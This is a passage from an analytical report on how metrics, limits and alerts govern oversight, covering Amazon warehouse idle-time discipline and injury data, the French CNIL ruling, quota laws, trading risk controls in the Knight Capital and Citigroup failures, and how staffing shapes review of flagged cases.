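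An average of 13 seconds per item is the same as 277 items an hour, so rate and takt time measure the same thing. A manager who looks at both learns nothing more about whether the worker lifted a box safely, and in the multitask model a second reward for speed only draws more effort away from care.

Managers see these data for each worker and for the whole site. One worker described a bar for each person on the manager's screen, grey during normal work and blue during time off task. The committee also obtained a spreadsheet with thousands of data points from one site on one day, including each worker's units per hour and the percentage of time on task. A summary page compares the site's results with goals from Amazon's corporate systems. Internal references suggest that managers at more than 60 sites use the same spreadsheet.

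A blue bar shows that scanning stopped, but not why. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the French case, reports Amazon's explanation that idle time typically results from failed equipment, an employee needing help with the task, or an unauthorised break. The first two call for a repair or training, so somebody has to find out the cause before interpreting the idle time.

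### When does a pause become time off task?

Amazon has changed how it defines "time off task". In a letter to members of Congress in November 2020, the company said that time off task began to accrue once at least five minutes of unplanned time had passed between scans. In letters to the committee in April and June 2024, it described two measures. "Unknown idle time" accrues when a worker, without a valid reason, is logged out of the workstation software for a total of at least 30 minutes, or is logged in but inactive. "Time off task" applies only to workers with more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift. A single 40-minute stop would count as time off task under the 2020 definition but not under the 2024 one, so a fall in the figures between those years could come entirely from the change of definition.

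*Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, from the British campaign group Foxglove, gives the most detailed procedure for handling time off task (TOT). It is a copy of undated instructions for managers at JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, New York. The instructions use a five-minute gap, which fits the definition in the 2020 letter, but they may be older or newer than that letter.

The manager enters three values in a tool: ten minutes for the team meeting, zero for the return from breaks and five for the gap time. The tool adds up each worker's gaps of five minutes or more. Each shift, every manager identifies the worker with the highest total (the "top offender" in the instructions) and has a "seek to understand" conversation with that person. If a true barrier, such as a fault in the labour tracking, accounts for some of the minutes, the manager can subtract them and may move on to the worker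 with the next highest total.

Before issuing any warning, the manager must consult human resources (HR), which reviews the notes, recommends a level of discipline and approves the text. If the total is high enough for a final warning or dismissal, HR also joins the conversation, which moves to an office, and the worker writes a statement. The manager must hold the conversation and issue any warning by the end of the worker's next scheduled shift.

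The outcome depends on the day's total and on the worker's record for time off task over the past 12 months:

| Total for the day | No earlier warning | Already on a first warning | Already on a final warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
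| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

Suppose a picker with no earlier warning has gaps of 12, 9, 4 and 15 minutes outside her breaks and meetings. The tool ignores the 4-minute gap and adds the others, which makes 36 minutes, enough for a first written warning. She explains that during the 12-minute gap she was helping at another station and the system failed to record the move. The manager checks and subtracts the 12 minutes, which leaves 24, so the picker gets no warning.

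In this example the manager notices a mistake, hears the explanation from someone who was there, and corrects the total before it does any harm. But he can correct only the total, because his instructions are to keep the gap time at five minutes. If he could set it to ten, the original gaps would have come to 27 minutes, below the 30-minute threshold, and she would not have needed an excuse. He also can't change the threshold or move the toilets closer. According to Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*, documents from a labour dispute at the Staten Island warehouse list time in the bathroom, conversations with colleagues and navigational errors as time off task.

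The five-minute setting also affects who looks idle. The tool ignores eight four-minute pauses, which total 32 minutes, but two 15-minute pauses are enough for a warning. A worker who dawdles between scans therefore does better on this measure than one who makes two long trips to a distant toilet, although dawdling would lower the worker's rate.

Whether a worker gets a warning also depends on her colleagues' idle time. If she has 31 minutes, she may get a warning unless someone else has 50 that day. According to the instructions, the goal is to make sure workers know that managers are checking, not to write everyone up. Workers do seem to know this. One told the committee's staff about keeping a timer running on a watch, and another carried a notebook in case a manager asked about a gap.

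### Forty-eight minutes in DuPont

According to one of Amazon's disciplinary records, a worker at a warehouse of about a million square feet in DuPont, Washington, had 48 minutes of unknown idle time one morning in December 2023. The worker said they had needed the toilet several times. The manager subtracted 14 minutes for walking there and back, confirmed that the toilet had been open, and issued a first written warning for the other 34.

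The manager had heard the explanation and had the power to deduct minutes. He or she evidently accepted part of it, but treated the time in the toilet itself as within the worker's control. A manager with a different view of what counts as a valid reason might have given no warning for the same 48 minutes. The longer threshold for time off task in the 2024 letters also doesn't protect workers from discipline for shorter periods, because 34 minutes of unknown idle time was enough for a warning here.

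In two cases from the same set of records, managers delivered the warning more than ten days after the idle time. Few people can account for a 12-minute gap ten days later, and a manager would find it just as hard to check their story. JFK8's rule about the next shift therefore protects workers, if managers follow it.

A worker who disagrees with a warning may be able to appeal. At JFK8, she can appeal to either the site leader or a panel with a majority of ordinary associates. Employees can appeal only certain disciplinary actions, and only after 90 days' service. Agency workers cannot appeal. The panel can reconsider her explanation, but it presumably uses the same definition of idle time as the manager did.

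### Who decided the Baltimore dismissals?

In a letter dated 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon answered a complaint about a worker's dismissal. The letter went to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints about unfair labour practices, and The Verge reported on it in April 2019. According to CBS News, the lawyer wrote that Amazon had fired about 300 full-time workers, about 10% of the workforce, at a Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in roughly a year.

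Conservative Daily News (2019), which retells The Verge's report, quotes the sentence that drew the most attention, which says that Amazon's system tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". The same article reports Amazon's statement to The Verge that supervisors can always override the system. In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon went further and said that its outside lawyer had got it wrong. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees had "turned over" for productivity reasons, and added that terminations at the site had fallen over the previous two years. Amazon therefore disputes the account of what supervisors did, but not the number of people who lost their jobs.

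The lawyer's sentence and the statement about overrides could both be true, because a program can write every dismissal notice without anyone's input and a supervisor can still cancel it. In Baum and Laux's terms, that supervisor is a switch, and the notice stands if he is too busy to read it. The manager and HR at JFK8 are a gate, since no warning goes out without them. But the JFK8 procedure covers idle time, while the Baltimore sentence covers productivity and quality, so one warehouse could use both arrangements. Judging the Baltimore arrangement would require knowing how many notices supervisors cancelled and what happened to supervisors who cancelled many.

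### A target that moves with the workforce

Amazon often says it has no fixed quotas. In its reply to the Senate report, it says it bases expectations on what the team at a site is achieving in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. Internal Canadian documents in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* set the expected level at the one 75% of workers reach or exceed. Workers in the bottom 5% become eligible for written warnings, which can eventually lead to termination.

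Amazon described a similar system to the committee in September 2024. The system compares each eligible worker with others who do the same work at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline, though the company says this rarely ends in termination. New workers are exempt until they have worked 160 hours.

A ranking of this kind always puts somebody at the bottom. If 200 people pick at a site, ten of them are in the slowest 5%, and there are still ten if everyone works 10% faster the next week. Even if the expected rate is posted on Monday, a picker can't know how many items she must pick by Friday to stay out of the bottom ten.

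In 2020 Amazon's rules included a second condition, that a worker's rate had to be half the expected rate or less. If the expected rate was 300, a picker who managed 200 was safe even if she was the slowest person in the building. The committee couldn't establish whether that condition still applies.

People do meet Amazon's expectations, which gives some support to its argument that they are achievable but doesn't show that the pace is safe. Workers told the committee's staff that they skipped precautions, such as using a ladder properly or asking for help with a heavy item, to keep up. If many people do this, their faster rates feed into the next target, and anyone who follows the safety rules looks slow.

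### The managers' own numbers

The site dashboard is used to supervise managers as well as workers. When a site misses its daily goals, its managers have to explain why to site and regional leaders.

At several sites at least, junior managers must also audit the slowest workers. In one audit, the manager has to ask a worker for the expected rate and takt time. For one stowing job, the right answers were 250 an hour and 12 seconds. In another, the manager checks whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items. One manager said the audits were among her daily "non-negotiables". Another said if her results were poor, her superiors would tell her that more audits would have improved them. The committee doesn't know how common these audits are across the company.

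These managers are often the people who hear workers' explanations. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to want to avert the risk, but a manager who accepts every reasonable explanation may have to defend a lower number the next morning. That gives her a reason to reject some of them, though she might still be fair.

Amazon paused disciplining warehouse workers over speed and quality in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. An internal team noticed that managers then issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. Perhaps the managers were looking for another way to put pressure on workers. But the pandemic probably also caused more real attendance and safety problems, so the increase is weak evidence of this at best.

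### Does the pace injure people?

The Senate staff's inquiry lasted 18 months and included tours of two sites. Nearly 500 current and former workers came forward, and staff interviewed 135 people. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, and Amazon supplied 285 documents. The committee didn't subpoena Amazon, which its staff blamed on political headwinds, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a press report on the website of the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

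Amazon objects that the 135 people interviewed are a tiny part of its US workforce of more than 800,000. The way they were recruited is a bigger problem than the sample's size. People who answer a senator's call for stories about unsafe warehouses are more likely than others to have been hurt, so the interviews can show what happens to some workers but not how often it happens.

The injury figures don't have this weakness. Employers must report an injury or illness to OSHA, the federal safety agency, if it needs more than first aid or leads to time off or lighter duties. The committee calculated Amazon's rate from those reports and compared it with the official average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, the comparison Amazon prefers.

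| Year | Amazon, recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers | All large warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon's rate was higher every year. The comparison also understates the gap, because the average consists mostly of Amazon's own warehouses. In 2023 the company ran 168 of the country's 255 large warehouses and employed nearly 80% of the people in them. Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all warehouses it doesn't run in each of the seven years from 2017 to 2023. Amazon replies that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average, so it makes sense to compare them with large ones.

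The company also points out that its recordable rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries became faster, but almost all of that fall happened between 2019 and 2020. It attributes the extra speed to keeping products closer to customers and removing steps, which is a fair reason not to treat delivery times as a measure of how fast people work.

None of these figures isolates the effect of targets or discipline, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots, staff turnover and products. The company's own studies came closer to measuring that effect.

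Amazon's Project Soteria began in 2020, after injury rates had fallen 40% below 2019 levels early in the pandemic. The team analysed 42 variables for about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It reported that injury risk rose with the rate of work, and that at some sites a worker's risk doubled after a first warning for speed. It also concluded that the pause in speed-related discipline had helped to reduce injuries. The team asked to extend the pause and to test more flexible time off, but senior leaders refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without harming productivity or prompt delivery. In October 2020 Amazon narrowed the group at risk of discipline from the slowest 5% to the slowest 3%, but later went back to 5%.

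The causes are hard to separate because Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March 2020, granted unlimited unpaid leave at about the same time, and paused the warnings two weeks later, all during a pandemic. The doubling of risk after a warning could also have another explanation, since a worker whose back already hurts may slow down, receive a warning and then report the injury.

In 2022 Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check this work. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries. Those who averaged 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might be intrinsically more likely to get injured, which it called "frailty". But it couldn't follow individuals over time, so it couldn't rule out that people had slowed down because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the rates that Amazon expected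 of each worker, so it couldn't measure the effect of those targets. Core AI noted that a high target might make people rush and get injured more often. The committee could not examine the data behind either team's work.

Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says it never used the project. It also cites a case in Washington state, where, after six weeks of testimony, a judge cancelled the state's safety citations and found that the regulator hadn't established that the pace of work was hazardous. Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards* reported that the regulator was appealing, and Amazon says the ruling was upheld. The ruling is a serious point in Amazon's favour, but it doesn't prove that there was no hazard.

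In a smaller trial in 2021, pickers at one Washington warehouse spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Musculoskeletal injuries (damage to muscles, joints and the back) fell by 50%. The average picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. One site over about three months is weak evidence, but it suggests that safety and output don't always conflict.

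Project Elderwand, from about the same time, proposed a rare limit on how fast people work. Its team estimated that a picker should handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour, and that this would cut the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. The actual average was 2,398 per shift. Software would track each picker's pace and stop assigning work to anyone working too fast, which would prevent the employer from demanding more.

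Amazon ran a preliminary trial and says the intervention was ineffective. But its witness in the Washington case said that technical problems kept the software from enforcing the upper limit. If so, the trial showed that the software didn't work, but it didn't test the limit itself. The project's report had warned that the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon could also have lowered the expected rates without new software.

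### The French case

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected Amazon in November 2019 and looked at two warehouses. On 27 December 2023 it fined the company's French logistics subsidiary €32 million. EDPB's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the CNIL's summary republished by the European Data Protection Board, lists three indicators that the CNIL considered illegal. The "Stow Machine Gun" flags an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" records ten minutes or more without a scan, and "latency under ten minutes" records interruptions of one to ten minutes.

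One of Amazon's warehouse indicators is unusual because it flags people for scanning items too quickly. Amazon said that quick scans tend to indicate a safety risk or an inventory mistake. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, accepted that preventing errors was a legitimate aim, but objected to tracking workers to the nearest second. It also thought Amazon could use weekly totals of idle time instead of real-time data. Under the existing system, workers were under pressure to justify even short interruptions. Supervisors could also consult 31 days of data on each person, and Amazon sent "awareness letters" to workers who had too much idle time or whose weekly performance had fallen by more than 10%.

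On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned the finding on all three indicators and reduced the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on administrative case law, confirms that the court partly annulled the decision. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the court found that the Stow Machine Gun helps identify errors and doesn't oblige anyone to work at a given speed. The court considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because it registers only idle periods of more than ten minutes and doesn't govern legal breaks. It accepted the latency indicator because it covers only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

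The rest of the fine is based mainly on the 31-day storage period, which Amazon had failed to justify for each indicator. The company also did not contest several other breaches, including poor information for temporary workers and weak security for its video surveillance.

The ruling does not approve all idle-time dashboards. The court relied partly on the ten-minute threshold, so a five-minute one like JFK8's might not pass. Because the case was about privacy, the court could approve an indicator without asking whether supervisors draw the right conclusions from it. Data storage determined most of the fine, though its connection with oversight is less obvious. During the proceedings, Amazon announced that it would keep the data for seven days. Deleting scans after a week could leave a worker without the evidence to contest an old warning, but it also prevents managers from using those scans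 to build a case ten days later.

### Laws on warehouse quotas

By December 2024 four US states, including New York, had passed laws that require warehouse employers to tell workers about any quota and the discipline for missing it. California used its own law to fine Amazon nearly $6 million in June 2024. Amazon again said that it has no fixed quotas. The reach of a disclosure law therefore depends on how it defines "quota". If the word means only a permanent number, a company that recalculates its expectations every week may have nothing to disclose.

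The Warehouse Worker Protection Act, a federal bill that the Senate HELP Committee recommended, would address part of this problem. An employer would have to describe in writing how it sets and monitors a quota, even one that changes. The bill would also forbid any quota that prevents workers from following safety standards or using the toilet, and quotas would have to allow reasonable time to get there.

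A written notice would help a worker understand a warning and perhaps spot a mistake in it. It wouldn't slow the pace of work. A ban on unsafe quotas could, but only if an inspector can show that the quota itself, and not some other feature of the job, keeps people from working safely. The Washington case suggests that this is hard to prove.

The injury rates in the table can't show what the state laws have achieved, because they combine those four states with the rest of the country. OSHA publishes injury records for individual sites, so researchers can compare warehouses in these states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after each law took effect. They would need employers' records of expected and actual work rates to study the pace of work in the same way.

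## Can limits and alerts contain automated trading?

Trading firms mostly need numbers that limit activity, unlike Amazon's rates, which are targets that push people to go faster. A trading program can send hundreds of orders a second, so a mistake can cost millions before anyone has read the first order. Firms therefore use limits that stop the program automatically, as regulators in the US and Europe require. The regulators have also published detailed accounts of two failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in 2022.

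### An order's path to the exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 100,000 shares that trade at about £5 each. Buying them all at once would probably push the price up, so the broker gives the job to an algorithm, which splits it into 200 orders of 500 shares and sends them out over the day. Traders call the fund's instruction the parent order and the pieces child orders.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually known as RTS 6, sets the broker's main duties in Britain and the EU. Before using an algorithm, the broker must limit the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the size and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of exchanges it may use.

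Each child order then has to pass several checks before it leaves the firm. A price collar blocks it if a misplaced decimal point has turned £5 into £50. Ceilings on value and volume block an order for 500,000 shares when the algorithm should have sent 500. A message limit stops the firm from sending an exchange too many new, changed or cancelled orders. A throttle counts how often a strategy has run and disables it after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee turns it back on.

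A program could still buy far too much through many small, ordinary orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires the firm to limit its total risk and block orders that would breach those limits. An order counts towards the pre-trade limits as soon as the firm sends it. If the firm counted only completed trades, a program could send £10 million of orders while the running total was still zero. A firm can also add a loss limit, which shuts down a strategy once it has lost a set amount.

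Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the exchange itself must limit the number of orders each member sends per second and have a way to manage volatility, such as pausing trading after a sharp price move.

While the orders are live, the trader and an independent risk team must both monitor them, and their system must raise any alert within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill switch, which cancels orders that are still waiting to trade but can't undo completed trades. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, lets firms build the kill switch from several switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them.

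Afterwards the firm compares its records with the exchange's and runs surveillance software that looks for market manipulation. The alerts aren't due until the next trading day, which may be soon enough to catch a trader who cheats a little every week but is too late to stop a program that is losing money by the second.

### Who sets the ceiling?

The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to firms that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also be reasonably designed to stop duplicate orders and orders with an obviously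 wrong price or size. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Neither rule gives a figure for the maximum order size. RTS 6 refers only to orders that are "uncommonly large", and the firm decides what is uncommon. This is sensible, because a broker for small investors and a bank that trades whole stock indices need different limits. But a firm can then have every kind of limit on the list and set them too high to stop anything.

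Under RTS 6, a firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management team has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. Someone other than the trader therefore has to review the order, whereas with a soft alert the trader who may have made a mistake decides whether it is one.

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The official British text of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, Article 15*, which covers pre-trade controls, was up to date with all known changes in June 2026. The EU maintains its own text, so a firm that trades in both places has to check both.

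### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened there on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits parent orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The missed server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter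 elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. To understand them, a reader would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, and Knight had stopped using it nine years earlier.

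The 212 customer orders that reached the eighth server, all of which Knight had received before the market opened, set off Power Peg. The old function kept sending child orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Over 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

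One of Knight's limits kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. Another set a maximum of $2 million for the account where the unexplained trades were piling up, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a hard block at $2 million would probably have stopped the router almost at once. This would have annoyed many customers, since the router handled at least 1% of US share trading, but Knight would have lost much less money.

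Senior employees noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or raise alerts, and on busy days it lagged and showed wrong figures. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the growing ones came from. The technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

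Knight's staff noticed the problem in time to prevent most of the loss and had the power to act, but they didn't understand the fault. They undid the latest change, which is a reasonable first guess when a system misbehaves, but this made the problem worse. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do that.

Knight had missed the gap in its own reviews. Before the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't ask what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

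### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup the software did roughly what a person told it to. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at the bank's London securities business wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. These details come from the *Final Notice* (2024), which sets out the case of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the bank's two British regulators.

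The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a single pop-up appeared with 711 lines of warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank's other regulator, adds that 65 of the lines came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. A second pop-up then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

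An algorithm took over from there and began to sell the shares in small pieces, on a schedule meant to last the rest of the day. Automated controls removed most of the basket at various points along the way:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on the order screen cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
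| Trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended. That total includes shares sold from many orders that the system later suspended partway through. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £27,766,200 and £33,880,000.

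The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and a desk that usually looked after clients' orders was covering for it. The covering desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds and didn't escalate them. It was busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and it rang other desks and read newswires to find out. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the basket had stopped trading, and got no reply.

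The trader found the mistake alone. At 09:07 they opened a risk screen, expecting a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion from the client's trade, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. The alerts on the other desks contained plenty of information about the orders, but only the trader knew what the exposure should have been.

### Why did the blocks do better than the warnings?

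The bank's hard blocks on single orders stopped $248 billion because they didn't depend on anyone reading anything. The FCA was more interested in the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket in London. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and it would have cancelled all 349 orders. London had only a soft alert for baskets above $100 million. That alert went off, but the same data failure had removed the figure, so it showed only a message that the system couldn't find the basket's value. The trader would also have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see the message.

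Reading 711 lines at two seconds each takes nearly 24 minutes, so even an attentive trader would have skipped most of them. The FCA blamed the design and believes that good pop-ups make traders pause and reconsider. A single line with the correct total would certainly have been easier to take in, but the trader also clicked through the second pop-up, which was short and included a total of $196 billion. One case can't show how often clear warnings fail, but it suggests that better wording isn't enough when the potential loss is this large.

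A habit of dismissing alerts may have played a part. In November 2020 another trader on the desk closed a pop-up that described a real fault, and explained that traders often saw it because of market data problems. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that internal auditors had warned in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. If someone had counted the overrides, a very high rate would have shown managers that the alerts had stopped working.

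Hard blocks also need maintenance, and the same notice describes several ways Citigroup's deteriorated. One control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far from its level at the start of the order. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the turmoil of March 2020 and didn't review it again until after the incident, more than two years later. On another system, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times in 14 months without knowing that they needed approval. In January 2021 the trading business asked engineers to turn off some redundant checks, and because of a software bug this also turned off a check for duplicate orders. In May the bank sent an exchange around 600 orders a second for a single stock, more than a million in all, before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before the bank did, because the disabled check produced no alerts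 and the bank's risk teams saw nothing unusual.

A limit can also cause trouble when it works as intended. In May 2018 an exchange correctly rejected a Citigroup order to buy 3.5 million shares because it was worth more than €20 million. The exchange also rejected a matching order to sell the same shares, but staff at the desk didn't know this or what the two orders were for. They split the buy order in two and resubmitted the first part, so the bank bought 2 million shares in the closing auction without the matching sale. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

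### What a limit can't judge

After the incident, Citigroup added the $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the ceiling for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits would stop a repeat of the same mistake, but not a smaller one. If the trader had typed one zero too many in the correct field, the basket would have been worth $580 million, or about $1.7 million for each stock, well under both ceilings. The bank would have had to rely on the soft alert at $100 million. A much lower hard limit might have caught the extra zero, but the client's trade that morning created an exposure of more than $1 billion, so the desk may need to place large baskets quite often.

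A ceiling only separates unusual orders from usual ones, so it can miss an ordinary-looking order that nobody wanted. At Knight, most of the individual child orders probably looked ordinary, but they were wrong because the customers already had their shares. The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault within seconds, whatever the size of each order.

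Citigroup could similarly have compared the basket with the client's trade it was meant to offset. The trader in effect did this at 09:07, eleven minutes after sending the order. Software could do it beforehand if the firm recorded each order's purpose in a form that a program can check. The check would still depend on somebody entering the purpose correctly and on the client's request making sense.

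### What the enforcement cases leave out

The most recent broad check of these controls in Britain found better results than either case. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all of them had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, an order that breached a control couldn't leave the firm's servers. Most firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, often with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

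Most of the weaknesses were in the work supporting the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a given limit, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the limits worked. Testing was sometimes too simple to cover stressful market conditions. Sometimes a few employees had to handle a very large number of alerts about possible market abuse, a problem that banks also have with money-laundering alerts. Some firms did check their judgement by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts again.

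The FCA worked from the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. These are good evidence that the controls existed and that most firms took them seriously, but weaker evidence of what would happen during a real error, since Knight's staff had also reviewed their list of controls and found them satisfactory. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal commitments to make the necessary improvements.

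Enforcement cases have the opposite bias, because regulators investigate when a firm loses a lot of money or a market moves sharply, and they seldom have a reason to publish anything about an order that a price collar stopped. Even serious cases are rare. The Citigroup fine was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The public knows that Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders only because other orders got through. The SEC's order against Knight mentions only in a footnote that the firm had an automatic shutdown for some strategies that lost too much money.

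These cases therefore don't show how often limits succeed. A firm could work this out for itself, because its systems record every blocked order and override, but it would need to check whether each blocked order was a mistake and whether each override was justified. In August 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority asked firms to use their past incidents and near misses to decide which controls to automate first. Citigroup's self-assessment in March 2021 didn't mention its past incidents or near misses.

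## What happens when staffing and targets shape case review?

On the morning of Citigroup's mistake, 284 alerts reached a desk too busy to act on them. Many organisations have more alerts than their staff can investigate even on an ordinary day. Someone then has to decide which cases to skip, or how little time to spend on each, and the dashboard may not show that anyone made this decision.

### From a score to a disposition

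Most systems that send cases to people compare a score with a threshold, as the refund engine does. Cases above the threshold go into a queue, where a reviewer examines each one and records an outcome, or disposition, such as "pay", "refuse" or "no further action". At a bank, the software scores transactions for signs of money laundering, and the disposition may be a report to the authorities.

An organisation can set the threshold for review in two ways. It can choose a score and review every case above it, so that the number of reviews depends on what customers do. Or it can fix the number of reviews and let the threshold vary. If the refund desk reviews the 175 highest-scoring claims each day, a claim that scores 80 might be reviewed on a quiet Tuesday but not in the week after Christmas, when more people send in false claims, even though it is equally suspicious both times.

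### Twelve minutes of work in two

Suppose the retailer adds a fraud check that flags 1,000 claims a day. Properly reviewing a flagged claim takes 12 minutes instead of the usual three, because the reviewer has to ring the courier and compare photographs. The five reviewers drop all other work and, after breaks and a team meeting, have seven hours each. Together they have 2,100 minutes, or 2.1 minutes per claim. At 12 minutes each, they can review 175 claims a day, which leaves 825 without a proper review.

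The operations manager has four ways to close the gap, and she can combine them:

| Response | What happens to the claims | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hire 24 more reviewers | All 1,000 get a proper review | Staff costs almost six times as high |
| Raise the threshold until it flags only 175 | 825 go through without a review | Every flagged claim reviewed on time |
| Cut reviews to 2.1 minutes | All 1,000 get a glance | Every flagged claim reviewed on time, and a high count for each reviewer |
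| Let a backlog build up | 825 more claims wait each day | A growing number of overdue claims |

After 20 working days the backlog stands at 16,500 claims, or 94 days' work, so a customer who joins the end of the queue will wait more than four months. But the manager's superiors can see from the backlog that she is short of staff. A higher threshold or a shorter review hides the shortage and makes the figures look better, so a manager whose superiors judge her by the dashboard has a reason to raise the threshold or shorten reviews.

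### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

American banks must look for suspicious transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. For years U.S. Bank, one of the country's largest, limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle. The fullest account of this is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in an agreement with prosecutors.

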